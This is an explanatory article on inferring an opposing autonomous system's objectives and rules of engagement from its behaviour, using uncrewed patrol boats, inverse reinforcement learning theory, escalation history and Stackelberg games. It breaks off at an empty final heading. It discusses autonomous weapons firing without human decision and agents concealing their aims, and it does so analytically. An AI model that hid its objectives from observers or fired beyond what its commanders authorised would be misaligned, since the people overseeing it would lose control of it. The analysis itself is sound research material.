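# Inferring an opposing AI system's objectives from its behaviour

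## What is inferred, from what evidence, and how it goes wrong

Inferring an opposing AI system's objectives from its behaviour means working out what an adversary's automated system is meant to achieve and when it will use force. Navies have to do this when uncrewed vessels meet at sea, as do network defenders when an intrusion runs without a human operator. Observers can see the system's movements, signals and effects, but usually not its code or orders. Methods for parts of the problem come from machine learning, economics, game theory and air defence. Historians and strategists have studied what happens when people get the answer wrong.

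### One track, four causes

In an invented case, an uncrewed patrol boat leaves harbour and steers towards a line that the neighbouring state treats as its maritime boundary. It slows five hundred metres short of the line, turns and goes home. The neighbour's own uncrewed patrol boat is on station and records the whole track on radar.

At least four causes would produce that track. The boat's software may contain a rule against crossing the line. The boat may have burned half its fuel and had to turn back to get home. A sensor may have failed, so that the control program lost track of the boat's position and fell back on a return-to-base routine. Or the operator may have sent the boat as a feint, to learn which radars switch on and how quickly the other side moves to meet it. These causes lead to different forecasts, but one recording is not enough to tell them apart.

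| Cause of the turn | Next trip, from a harbour nearer the line | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the software | Turns at the same place | Turning point stays fixed whatever the distance sailed |
| Fuel limit | May well cross | Turning point moves with the distance sailed |
| Sensor fault | Hard to say | Other odd movements, or a repair |
| Feint | Depends on what the first trip recorded | Other units shift to exploit what it found |

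*First-Ever Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat* (Altman and Ellis-Jones, 2026) reported in September that Ukraine had claimed the first such kill, made with a machine gun. A month later, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) covered a first US deployment. Drone boats also malfunction. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one had stalled during a US Navy test off California and that, while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. If the two had belonged to rival navies, the collision would have looked much like a ramming attack on a distant radar.

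### The next move, the policy, the objective and the rules of engagement

The neighbour's question, "what is that boat doing?", covers four things. The next move is where the boat will go in the coming minutes. The policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. The objective is what its choices tend to bring about, or were intended to bring about. The rules of engagement are the orders or programmed conditions that determine when it may fire.

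Most technical work on the subject starts from a simplified agent, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out in its standard form. At each step the agent is in a state *s* (for the boat: position, fuel, what the radar shows) and takes an action *a*. A reward function *r*(*s*, *a*) gives each such pair a number. In chess the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The agent acts so as to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

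*r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + β *r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + β² *r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy, written π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability of each action in each state, and the reward function represents the objective. The model comes from dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman set out in 1957. Reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error, builds on it.

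Forecasting the next move is the easiest of the four tasks, and a program can do it well without any information about motive. In *Joint Object Tracking and Intent Recognition* (2023), a program tracked two objects near a protected area, and its estimated probability that one of them was bound for the area rose steeply as that object headed there. If such a program tracked the patrol boat, its estimate would rise until the turn and fall afterwards under all four causes.

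Military intent assessment goes further by labelling a target's intent. It comes from air defence, where operators must rank incoming threats in order of priority. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes a current system that labels intent as hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. The program identifies the type of aircraft it is tracking, combines that with the aircraft's movement relative to its own, and applies preset rules to choose a label. It chose correctly 93 per cent of the time in a case study of eight targets, using data the researchers had generated themselves. The study did not test whether the program could detect a hidden purpose, because none of the targets had one.

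Opponent modelling, which means building a model that predicts another player from its past play, grew out of game theory and chess. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) traces it to Brown's "fictitious play" of 1951, in which each player treats the frequencies of the other's past moves as the other's strategy. Later models predict an opponent's actions, its class of behaviour (such as "aggressive"), or its goals and beliefs. The simplest models estimate the opponent's policy. They can win games against a steady opponent, but the policy holds only in the surroundings that shaped it. If the patrol boat gets a larger fuel tank, the old record of its turning points may no longer predict where it turns.

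Recovering an agent's objective is harder than predicting its behaviour in familiar situations, but it can help predict what the agent will do in new ones. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a record of an agent's actions and looks for a reward function that those actions would maximise. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced it to machine learning. Economists had separately reached much the same problem by studying how people make choices over time. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with so little variation that past behaviour alone could not show what a lower tax would do. Researchers estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax, then used those preferences to compute what owners would do under rates nobody had tried. A defender would similarly like to learn an adversary's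 objective in peacetime and use it to predict the adversary's conduct in an unprecedented crisis.

Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, tested whether IRL could help identify a side's strategy in 36 simulated infantry battles. One side always assaulted, while the other assaulted, flanked or fell back. A classifier named the second side's strategy correctly 72 per cent of the time using rewards recovered by IRL, and 61 per cent of the time using a summary of the behaviour itself. That is a difference of four battles, and the classifier had only three known strategies to choose from. In seven battles the forces started very close together and units died quickly, so the software had little time to carry out any strategy. Because an objective shows up in behaviour only when there is room to pursue it, the rewards recovered from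 those battles formed a separate group in which the strategies were mixed together.

IRL also assumes that the behaviour was competent. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that updates its estimate of an adversary's goals with each new observation, as a defender would need to do in real time. The method assumes that the adversary acts close to optimally, and it fixes the mathematical form of the goal in advance. If a boat stalled, a method that assumed near-optimal behaviour and made no allowance for breakdowns would assign a high reward to sitting still. Ng and Russell found that, even with perfect data from a faultless agent, many reward functions fit the same policy, and later mathematical work has made this result more precise.

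Even knowing a system's true objective would not be enough to predict its behaviour. Two boats with the same reward function but different engines will behave differently. A boat's rules of engagement are also hard to infer from its objective or its policy on ordinary patrols, because a rule about firing affects behaviour only when its condition is met, so there is no record of how a boat responds to fire if it has never come under fire.

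Published rules are of limited help. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, a reference work for US military lawyers, defines rules of engagement as directives that "delineate the circumstances and limitations" under which US forces start or continue combat. The rules reflect national policy, the needs of the mission and the law. The self-defence part is public: a unit may respond to a hostile act, meaning an actual use of force, or to hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent force, which is judged by its own legal test. Much of the rest is secret. Commanders can also add measures for a particular mission, and senior authorities can declare a force hostile, after which US units may attack it without waiting for it to do anything. A boat could then draw fire for the same approach that drew none the day before, and neither side's earlier behaviour would have given warning.

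### Machines and commanders

An officer who turns a ship back usually knows why and can explain over the radio. With an uncrewed boat, an observer can confuse at least three things: the objective built into the software, the operator's orders, and the national policy of the state that owns the boat. Suppose the developers rewarded the software for covering as much sea as possible, the operator wanted to observe the neighbour's radars, and the government wanted to avoid incidents that month. The boat's approach to the line then reflects the software's objective and the operator's orders, but the neighbour's foreign ministry will probably ask about national policy.

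The system's owner may not know how it will behave either. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, points out that code trained on limited data adds uncertainty for the side that deploys it as well as for its adversary. Sacks imagines a naval blockade of autonomous weapons that fire on any foreign vessel within a set distance. Stability then depends on whether the weapons behave predictably and whether the owner has communicated this to the approaching side. If the owner says the weapons will fire but the software is unreliable, the blockade remains stable only until the other side finds out. If the weapons are reliable but the other side doubts it, the approaching captain has to guess whether they will fire.

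A software update can also replace the policy of a whole fleet overnight without visibly changing the ships, whereas retraining a navy's officers takes years. Albrecht and Stone note that early modelling methods assumed fixed behaviour to keep the problem manageable, while newer ones allow for some adaptation. An unannounced update is harder to handle than gradual learning because it may suddenly make months of careful observation obsolete.

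Albrecht and Stone distinguish agents that choose independently from agents whose choices are correlated. If ten human captains turn toward the line in the same minute, somebody almost certainly gave an order. Ten boats running the same program may turn together because they all received the same stray signal, so simultaneous movement, which has always been good evidence of command, is much weaker evidence in their case. The duplication also helps the observer, because whatever they learn about one boat applies to the other nine.

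A program that does not learn or randomise is in one respect easier to predict than most officers, because it does the same thing every time the situation is the same. But the observer may not be able to tell when two situations are the same. Rawat and Rust explain that a fixed rule can look random to an outsider who sees only part of what the agent acts on. The patrol boat, for instance, may be acting on its fuel gauge, which the observer cannot see.

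### Four misattributions

A misattribution is a wrong conclusion about who acted, whether the act was intentional, who authorised it, or why it was done. Four kinds matter most here, and *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan et al., 2008), a study from the research institute RAND, gives historical cases of three.

The plainest error is blaming the wrong actor. Nobody knows who fired the first shot at Lexington in 1775; neither commander had ordered it, and a war followed. In the Gulf of Tonkin in August 1964, two US destroyers spent hours defending themselves against an attack that was not happening, and the United States bombed North Vietnamese naval facilities in response. Uncrewed vessels make this error easier, because there is no crew to hail and sometimes no notice that they are coming. Marine Technology News' *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* (2026) reports a US Coast Guard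 complaint that several had operated near major West Coast ports without prior coordination, which limited the Coast Guard's ability to assess the risk.

An observer can also mistake an accident for a deliberate act. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. In the patrol-boat case, an observer would make a similar error by assuming the boat crossed the line deliberately when its position sensor had failed.

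The third error is to read a local rule as national policy. During NATO's air campaign in Bosnia in 1995, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one target only because they suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw a major escalation. Militaries make this error easy because they deliberately write their rules in layers. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, theatre headquarters such as US Central Command draw up their own orders from standing rules first published in 1994, and commanders below them may add more. An adversary can also make the opposite mistake and read a national statement as a change in the rules. It could easily have done so in March 2026, when the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, promised "no stupid rules of engagement". *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) explains that the actual rules start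 from a standing baseline, which commanders tailor to the mission, the place and the threat.

The last error is mistaking inability for restraint. If the boat turns back because it is low on fuel, the neighbour may conclude that its owner respects the line, and go on believing this until someone fits a bigger tank. Threat assessment tries to guard against this error by separating capability, the power to do harm, from intent, the will to do it. But the two are inferred from overlapping evidence. *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation* (2009) includes speed and direction of travel among the cues for both, so a slow approach may mean a cautious operator or a weak engine.

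### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Morgan and colleagues define escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds are subjective, so an act that one side considers routine can cross a significant threshold for the other.

In deliberate escalation, an actor knowingly crosses a threshold, as Germany did with unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. In inadvertent escalation, the actor acts deliberately but does not know that the act crosses the other side's threshold. When UN forces pushed into North Korea in 1950, they considered whether China might intervene and dismissed it. China had tried to warn the United States, but too subtly, and did not realise that the Americans had missed the point. Historians long placed China's threshold at the Yalu river,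 on the border, but later work in Chinese records suggests that it was the 38th parallel, far to the south. A boat's software, with only seconds to infer a threshold, may make the same mistake that historians seem to have made with decades to study the evidence.

Accidental escalation comes from acts that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction, a misidentified target or an unauthorised shot. It also includes cases where forces follow routines their leaders know nothing about, as US units did in the Cuban missile crisis. By this definition, an autonomous boat escalates by accident if it opens fire exactly as programmed in circumstances no commander foresaw or would have approved.

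Getting the category right matters because the remedies differ. Threats can deter a deliberate step, but they are useless against an inadvertent one or an accident. Preventing an inadvertent step requires the other side to learn that a threshold exists, while preventing an accident requires better equipment, procedures and training. Morgan and colleagues add that the remedies can conflict, because preparations meant to deter an attack may make accidents more likely.

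Such errors seldom lead to war on their own, according to CNAS (2024), a Washington research institute, which argues that few conflicts in history broke out without policymakers' authorisation. The record above mostly supports this. Bombs fell on London by mistake in August 1940, but Britain ordered the raid on Berlin that followed. In such cases, a misreading causes damage when someone believes it and authorises a reply. Sacks's blockade fires on anything inside a set distance, so no person makes that decision in the first exchange.

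## Theory: why many objectives fit the same behaviour

Suppose the patrol boat's software ignores observers, so the boat has no reason to bluff. Suppose also that the neighbour knows exactly how often the boat takes each action in every situation it has met. A real confrontation is much harder, because the other side responds to its observer and may conceal its purpose. But even in this easy case, the neighbour cannot work out a unique objective, though mathematicians can describe fairly exactly what remains unknown.

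### From a policy back to a reward

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines it using the states, actions, reward function and discount factor of the simplified agent described earlier, but writes the discount factor as γ instead of β. The definition adds the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) can depend on the current state *s*, the action *a* and the next state *s*′.

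IRL takes the policy and everything else in the process as given, and looks for *R*. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. When the reward depends only on the state, the answer is a list of inequalities, which Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, writes in terms of costs. In terms of rewards, every action *a* must satisfy

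(*P*π − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*π)⁻¹ *R* ≥ 0

*R* lists the reward for each state. *P*π is the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, *P*ₐ is the same table when it takes action *a* in every state, and *I* is the identity matrix. The product (*I* − γ*P*π)⁻¹*R* gives the long-run value of each state if the agent follows its policy. The inequality therefore requires that, from every state, the policy leads to states at least as valuable, on average, as those *a* leads to.

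The reward functions that pass make up the feasible set. If *R* passes, so does 2*R*, and if two reward functions pass, so does their sum. The set therefore cannot narrow to a single reward function unless that function is zero everywhere.

### The Bayesian form

The inequalities treat every feasible reward function alike and make no allowance for mistakes. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead derived a probability for each reward function, by combining the agent's recorded actions *X* with what the observer believed beforehand:

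*P*(*R* | *X*) ∝ *P*(*X* | *R*) *P*(*R*)

*P*(*R*) is the prior, the probability the observer gave to *R* before seeing the record. *P*(*X* | *R*) is the likelihood, the probability of that record if *R* were the true reward function. The sign ∝ leaves out a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Shinde and Doshi (2025), in *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who apply the method to computer intruders, write the likelihood as a product over all the recorded steps:

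*P*(*X* | *R*) = ∏ exp(β*Q*\*(*s*, *a*; *R*)) / Σₐ′ exp(β*Q*\*(*s*, *a*′; *R*))

*Q*\*(*s*, *a*; *R*) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts optimally from then on. The exponential turns this value into a positive weight that is larger for better actions. The denominator sums the weights of all actions available in that state, so that the fraction is a probability.

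In this formula, β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. If the boat can only turn back or cross the line, and turning back is worth one point more, it turns back 50 per cent of the time when β is 0, 73 per cent when β is 1, and over 99 per cent when β is 5. Researchers call such an agent Boltzmann-rational.

The formula also shows what happens when two reward functions predict the same behaviour. Their likelihoods are equal for any record, so they cancel:

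*P*(*R*₁ | *X*) / *P*(*R*₂ | *X*) = *P*(*R*₁) / *P*(*R*₂)

If a hostile objective and a harmless one make the recorded behaviour equally probable, an analyst who started out thinking the hostile one twice as likely will still think so after ten thousand recorded trips.

### Reward functions that no record can separate

The simplest problem case is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then earns the same, so all are optimal and the zero reward fits any behaviour. Martin, in lecture notes on IRL, describes an early remedy, which is to prefer the reward function under which the best action beats the second best by the widest margin. This gives the analyst a usable answer, but the preference for wide margins is a convention that the observed behaviour does not support. The Bayesian formula handles the zero reward better. If all actions are worth the same, a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses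 at random, and a boat with two options would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of turning back ten times out of ten.

Rescaling is another source of ambiguity. Doubling all the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. For a one-off choice, any transformation that keeps the options in the same order leaves the best choice unchanged, and Krishnamurthy concludes that a single best estimate of an agent's utility is not useful and that analysts should estimate a set. When rewards add up over time, scaling some more than others can change which total is larger, so the scaling must be uniform to guarantee the same best policy. This ambiguity is mostly harmless, but it limits comparisons between agents. In the likelihood, β multiplies *Q*\*, so a boat with weak preferences and few errors looks exactly like one with strong preferences and many errors.

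Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, is less obvious. It gives each state a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and changes the reward to

*R*₂(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*₁(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Let Φ be 10 in the zone just short of the boundary line and 0 everywhere else, and let γ be 0.9. On top of the original rewards, the boat now gains 9 points for entering the zone, loses 1 for each step it stays there and loses 10 for leaving. The extra points cancel. If the boat enters and leaves at the next step, it gets 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If it stays for one step in between, it gets 9 − 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 × 10 = 0. On any route, shaping changes the total by an amount that depends only on the starting state, so it cannot make one policy better than another. Even so, anyone reading the reward table would probably conclude that the designers wanted the boat to go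 to the line.

Skalse and colleagues added a transformation called *S*′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose that when the boat fires a warning shot, the approaching ship turns away 90 per cent of the time and is hit by mistake the other 10 per cent. One reward function gives 1 point only if the ship turns away, and another gives 9 points only if the ship is hit. Both make the shot worth 0.9 points on average, so if holding fire is worth 0.7, the boat fires under either.

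In heavy seas the boat's aim is worse, and a warning shot is as likely to hit the ship as to turn it away. The shot is now worth 0.5 under the first reward function, so the boat holds its fire, but 4.5 under the second, so it shoots. A neighbour that had seen the boat only in calm water could not have told which reward function the boat had.

For a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known β, Skalse and colleagues proved that shaping and redistribution account for all the ambiguity. A perfectly optimal agent leaves more ambiguity because it never takes its second choice, so any change to the reward that preserves the best actions also preserves the behaviour. An agent that sometimes errs makes small mistakes more often than large ones, and those frequencies reveal how much it values each option.

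### When the ambiguity matters

A navy that only wants a realistic simulator of the boat can ignore most of this. Rawat and Rust cite a 2004 result by Abbeel and Ng for rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as distance from the line or fuel used. A program can imitate the agent by matching its expected total of each feature, although this does not identify the weights.

Prediction is also safe as long as conditions stay the same. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any reward function recovered from a truly Boltzmann-rational agent ranks all policies correctly in the environment where the agent was observed. But this guarantee fails if the transition probabilities differ in even one state, and two reward functions that fit the old record equally well can then differ by the maximum amount possible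 under the paper's distance measure. Forecasts like the Danish car-tax one must therefore rest partly on assumptions about the form of people's preferences. Using an adversary's peacetime patrols to forecast its conduct in a crisis requires similar assumptions about the adversary.

If the analyst can assume that rewards depend only on states and actions, not on outcomes, redistribution no longer adds ambiguity. Observing the same agent in several environments also helps, and seeing its optimal behaviour in every possible environment would remove much of the ambiguity. In practice, a navy can hope to see its neighbour's boat in only a few kinds of weather and traffic.

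The boat's behaviour tells us even less about its objectives in situations it has never been in. Skalse and colleagues showed that the recorded movements of an optimal agent barely constrain its rewards in states it never visits. Those rewards only have to be too low for the agent to have sought the states out. If nobody has ever shot at the boat, its reward for shooting back could be very large, provided it is not large enough to make provoking an attack worthwhile.

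### Planner and reward

So far the observer has assumed that the agent pursues its objective with some skill. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They wrote about people, but the algebra works for any policy. They split the policy π, which is all the observer sees, into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so that *p*(*R*) = π, and it contains all the agent's skill and biases.

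For any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to π, because a planner can ignore its input and always output π. The boat's turn at the line could come from a perfect maximiser of a reward function that gives 1 point for whatever the boat does and 0 for anything else. It could also come from a perfect minimiser of the negative of that function, in which case the boat's objective is to do anything but turn back, and it reliably makes the worst choice for that objective. Or the boat could have no goal, with a zero reward and a planner that always outputs the turn. The zero reward is therefore possible again, although the Bayesian formula had seemed to rule it out.

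All three produce the same action in every state. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue that observing the agent in more environments does not necessarily help, whereas it does help with shaping and redistribution.

A scientist would normally choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. The three odd pairs are close to this minimum because they consist of the policy plus a few short instructions. Reversing the signs of any planner and its reward function also takes very little code, so simplicity cannot distinguish an objective from its opposite.

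The explanation a sensible analyst would accept is probably longer. "The boat avoids the line, but a navigation fault makes it turn early in a strong current" has to specify the fault and its size, whereas "the boat does what it does" needs no such detail. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, and support this with evidence that human biases are complicated. The argument also depends on a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which any chosen explanation is a single character long. Simplicity still fails as a criterion when it counts running time as well as length.

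They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which objectives are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about each other's motives because they share many of these assumptions.

Looking inside the agent can help too. In one of their examples, Alice holds a full house at poker, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his manner that he holds the tens. Her call fits both explanations, but an observer who could read her decision procedure would see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour, and whether it aimed at a win or a loss. Engineers with a captured boat might examine its code in the same way, provided that the variables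 mean what their names suggest.

### Does assuming competence settle it?

The natural reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that ordinary assumptions about competence rule out cases such as a boat that is trying to cross the line but fails every time. A theorem by Skalse and Abate largely supports this reply. Suppose the agent takes every action at least occasionally, and in each state takes the best action more often than any other. An analyst who uses the Boltzmann formula will then recover a reward function with the correct optimal policies, even if the agent's errors don't follow that formula. A boat that makes the best choice 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random would meet these conditions.

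So a modest assumption rules out both a boat with no goal and one that fails perfectly at its goal, even if the analyst hasn't measured the boat's skill. A stronger conclusion, such as the ranking of all policies, needs a stronger assumption. The analyst must be right that the agent follows the Boltzmann pattern and can be wrong only about β. Assuming that the agent is perfectly optimal leaves no such margin for error.

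The modest assumption of competence still has to hold in every state, and machines can violate it by making the same mistake repeatedly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues showing that repeated mistakes mislead methods designed for random ones. A helmsman's mistakes vary from day to day and tend to average out, but a sign error in a steering program produces the same wrong turn every time, and such a method will treat that turn as a preference. Assuming competence therefore deals well with philosophically odd explanations but poorly with software faults, which are the more likely problem at sea.

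The analyst also needs to know how the agent discounts the future and how its actions affect the world. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when these assumptions are wrong, on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies alike, to 1. For a very wide class of models, they found that any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, removes the guarantee that the inferred reward lies within 0.5 of the true one, a distance at which two reward functions are close to unrelated.

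The shaping example shows why. The extra points for visiting the zone near the line cancel exactly at γ = 0.9. An analyst who believes γ is 0.95 calculates 9 − 0.95 × 10 = −0.5 for entering and leaving, and concludes that the visit carries a small penalty. But the potential Φ can be any size. If it were 10,000 instead of 10, the penalty would be 500, which could outweigh everything else in the reward function.

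These worst-case results do not show how large the error usually is. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions in advance might avoid some of these worst cases, if the analyst can be sure that the true one is still included. They also proved that tiny changes in the observed policy can produce large errors in the reward, but their proof relies on reward functions very close to zero, which few real agents are likely to have. Still, in experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), cited by Skalse and Abate, wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them.

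*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that IRL still yields a well-defined reward function when its model of the agent's behaviour is wrong, but that function may not be the agent's own. There may therefore be no sign in the result that the model is wrong.

Mistakes about β matter less. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a wrong β is equivalent, within limits, to rescaling the reward. The bound on the agent's apparent shortfall from its objective grows with the square of the mismatch, so a 10 per cent error has little effect, while a 50 per cent error can have 25 times as much. The direction of the error also matters when there are few observations. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that its method did best in small grid worlds when it assumed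 the agent was less reliable than it really was. This makes sense, because an observer who overestimates an agent's reliability interprets its mistakes as deliberate choices. With few observations, a defender should probably assume that an adversary's system is somewhat less reliable than it looks.

Another approach sets a limit on the agent's incompetence without modelling it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) considers several imperfect agents and assigns each a maximum shortfall ε from the best possible total reward. The method keeps every reward function under which no agent falls short by more than its ε. Adding an agent never enlarges this feasible set, and always shrinks it if the agent spends enough time in new situations relative to its ε. If the agents together cover enough situations, none has to be close to optimal.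 Kim and colleagues also constructed cases in which two standard methods stay wrong by a fixed amount while theirs comes arbitrarily close to the right answer.

With an adversary, ε is hard to choose because navies do not publish the error rates of their boats. If the analyst sets ε too low, the true objective may drop out of the set. The method also requires all the agents to share an objective, and two boats under different orders may not. Even when the method works, a constant reward remains in the set, and the analyst needs another rule to exclude it.

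Some apparent incompetence comes from gaps in the observer's data. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) addresses settings such as hospitals, where a doctor may have acted on something that never reached the records. A sound decision then looks like a mistake, and standard IRL learns a misleading reward. The paper's method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the actions look optimal. An analyst could similarly work out how little fuel the patrol boat must have had for an early turn to make sense, and then judge whether that was plausible.

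### Thirty approaches without a shot

Suppose the neighbour's ships have approached the boat 30 times and it has never fired. Assume that the approaches were independent and comparable, each with the same probability *p* of drawing fire. The probability of 30 approaches without a shot is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this falls to 0.05:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

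A record without a shot is therefore compatible with a 9.5 per cent chance of firing on each approach. At that rate, there is a 63 per cent chance of drawing fire at least once in ten more approaches. A Bayesian calculation that starts with every value of *p* equally likely gives almost the same bound, 9.2 per cent. Lowering the first bound to 1 per cent takes 299 approaches without a shot, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes nearly 3,000.

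Independence is a doubtful assumption when software makes the decision. If the program does not randomise, and all 30 approaches looked identical to its sensors, the neighbour has in effect run one trial 30 times. The neighbour has learned that this exact approach is safe until the next software update. Its evidence about the wider range of approaches amounts to a single trial, for which the same formula gives an upper bound of 95 per cent.

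The approaches also have to be the same kind as the one the neighbour is worried about. Suppose one possible rule is never to fire, and another is to fire on any vessel that comes within 300 metres at more than 20 knots. If all 30 ships came slowly and stayed 500 metres away, both rules predict with certainty that no shot would be fired. The likelihoods are equal and cancel, as they would after 3,000 such approaches. The record therefore gives the neighbour's officers no reason to change what they believed before the first trip about a fast, close approach.

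## Theory: opponents that respond and opponents that conceal

So far we have assumed that the patrol boat behaves as if nobody were watching. In a confrontation, each side's best move depends on what the other does, so the boat's behaviour partly reflects the neighbour's. This helps the neighbour, because it can change its own conduct and see how the boat responds. But it also gives the boat's operator a reason to manage what the neighbour sees.

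### Best responses in two channels

Suppose a northern and a southern channel lead to the boundary line. Each day the neighbour chooses one to patrol and the boat chooses one to come up. The neighbour has narrowed the boat's reward function to two candidates. A shadowing boat earns 0.75 points for choosing the same channel as the patrol and 0.25 for choosing the other. An evading boat earns 0.25 for the same channel and 0.75 for the other.

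A player's best response is the action that earns it the most, given what the other player does. If the patrol always goes north, the best response is north for a shadowing boat and south for an evading one. In an equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Players in an equilibrium often choose at random. If the patrol is trying to shake off a shadowing boat, the boat can follow any predictable choice, so the only equilibrium is for both sides to pick each channel with equal probability.

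In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy, and a follower sees the policy and responds. The policy can include chance. For example, a navy might patrol the northern channel on 60 per cent of days without announcing which days. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a leader that estimates the follower's reward from its responses and then adopts the policy that looks best under that estimate. They measure the leader's error by how much reward it loses compared with a leader that knows the follower's true reward. This is less demanding than recovering the reward function exactly, because a mistake in the estimate adds no error if it leaves the leader's policy unchanged.

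### What one posture reveals

The follower in this model is imperfect in the same way as the Boltzmann-rational agent described earlier. If the leader takes action *a* with probability μ(*a*), the follower's average reward for a response *b* is

*r̄*(*b*) = Σₐ μ(*a*) *r*₂(*a*, *b*)

and it chooses *b* with probability

ν(*b*) = exp(η *r̄*(*b*)) / Σ_b′ exp(η *r̄*(*b*′))

Here *r*₂ is the follower's reward, and η does the job that β did before. Researchers call this formula a softmax. Dividing one response's probability by another's and taking the logarithm gives

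ln(ν(*b*₁) / ν(*b*₂)) = η (*r̄*(*b*₁) − *r̄*(*b*₂))

Suppose the neighbour keeps a ship at the line, and the boat withdraws 80 per cent of the time and stays the other 20 per cent. The odds are four to one, so with η set to 1, withdrawing is worth ln 4 ≈ 1.39 points more to the boat than staying. The neighbour could estimate this difference to within about 0.5 either way from a hundred days of observation. But the estimate applies only while the ship is at the line, so the neighbour can't use it to predict what the boat would do if the ship moved back a mile, or if there were three ships.

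A mixed posture makes even this number ambiguous. If the ship is at the line on half the days, and the boat has to choose before it knows whether the ship is there, then 1.39 is the average of two differences, one for each kind of day. Withdrawing might be worth 2.78 points more when the ship is there and nothing extra when it is away, which would mean the ship deters the boat. The figures could equally be reversed, which would mean the ship draws the boat in.

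In the two-channel game, a fixed patrol posture can hide the boat's objective. If the neighbour patrols each channel on half the days, both channels are worth 0.5 to the boat on average, whether it is shadowing or evading. The boat then goes north half the time in either case, so even ten thousand days of records would not reveal which it is doing.

The difference matters if the neighbour wants the boat to stay in the northern channel, perhaps because a cable runs under the southern one. The neighbour should always patrol north if the boat is shadowing it, and always south if the boat is evading it. With η at 1, the right choice brings the boat north 62 per cent of the time and the wrong choice 38 per cent. If the boat is more decisive, with η at 5, the figures are 92 and 8. Bergerault and colleagues used a pair of games like this to prove that watching one fixed pair of policies can be insufficient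 even with infinite data. For any fixed policy the leader follows, two follower rewards produce identical records but call for opposite policies from the leader. No method can then guarantee a better than even chance of keeping the loss small in both cases.

Bergerault and colleagues also cite a result by Freihaut and Ramponi that an observer sometimes cannot tell whether a game is cooperative or competitive. This can happen in the channels example if the neighbour also wants to keep the vessels apart. An evading boat shares that goal and a shadowing boat opposes it, but the half-and-half record fits both.

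### Planning with a set of payoffs

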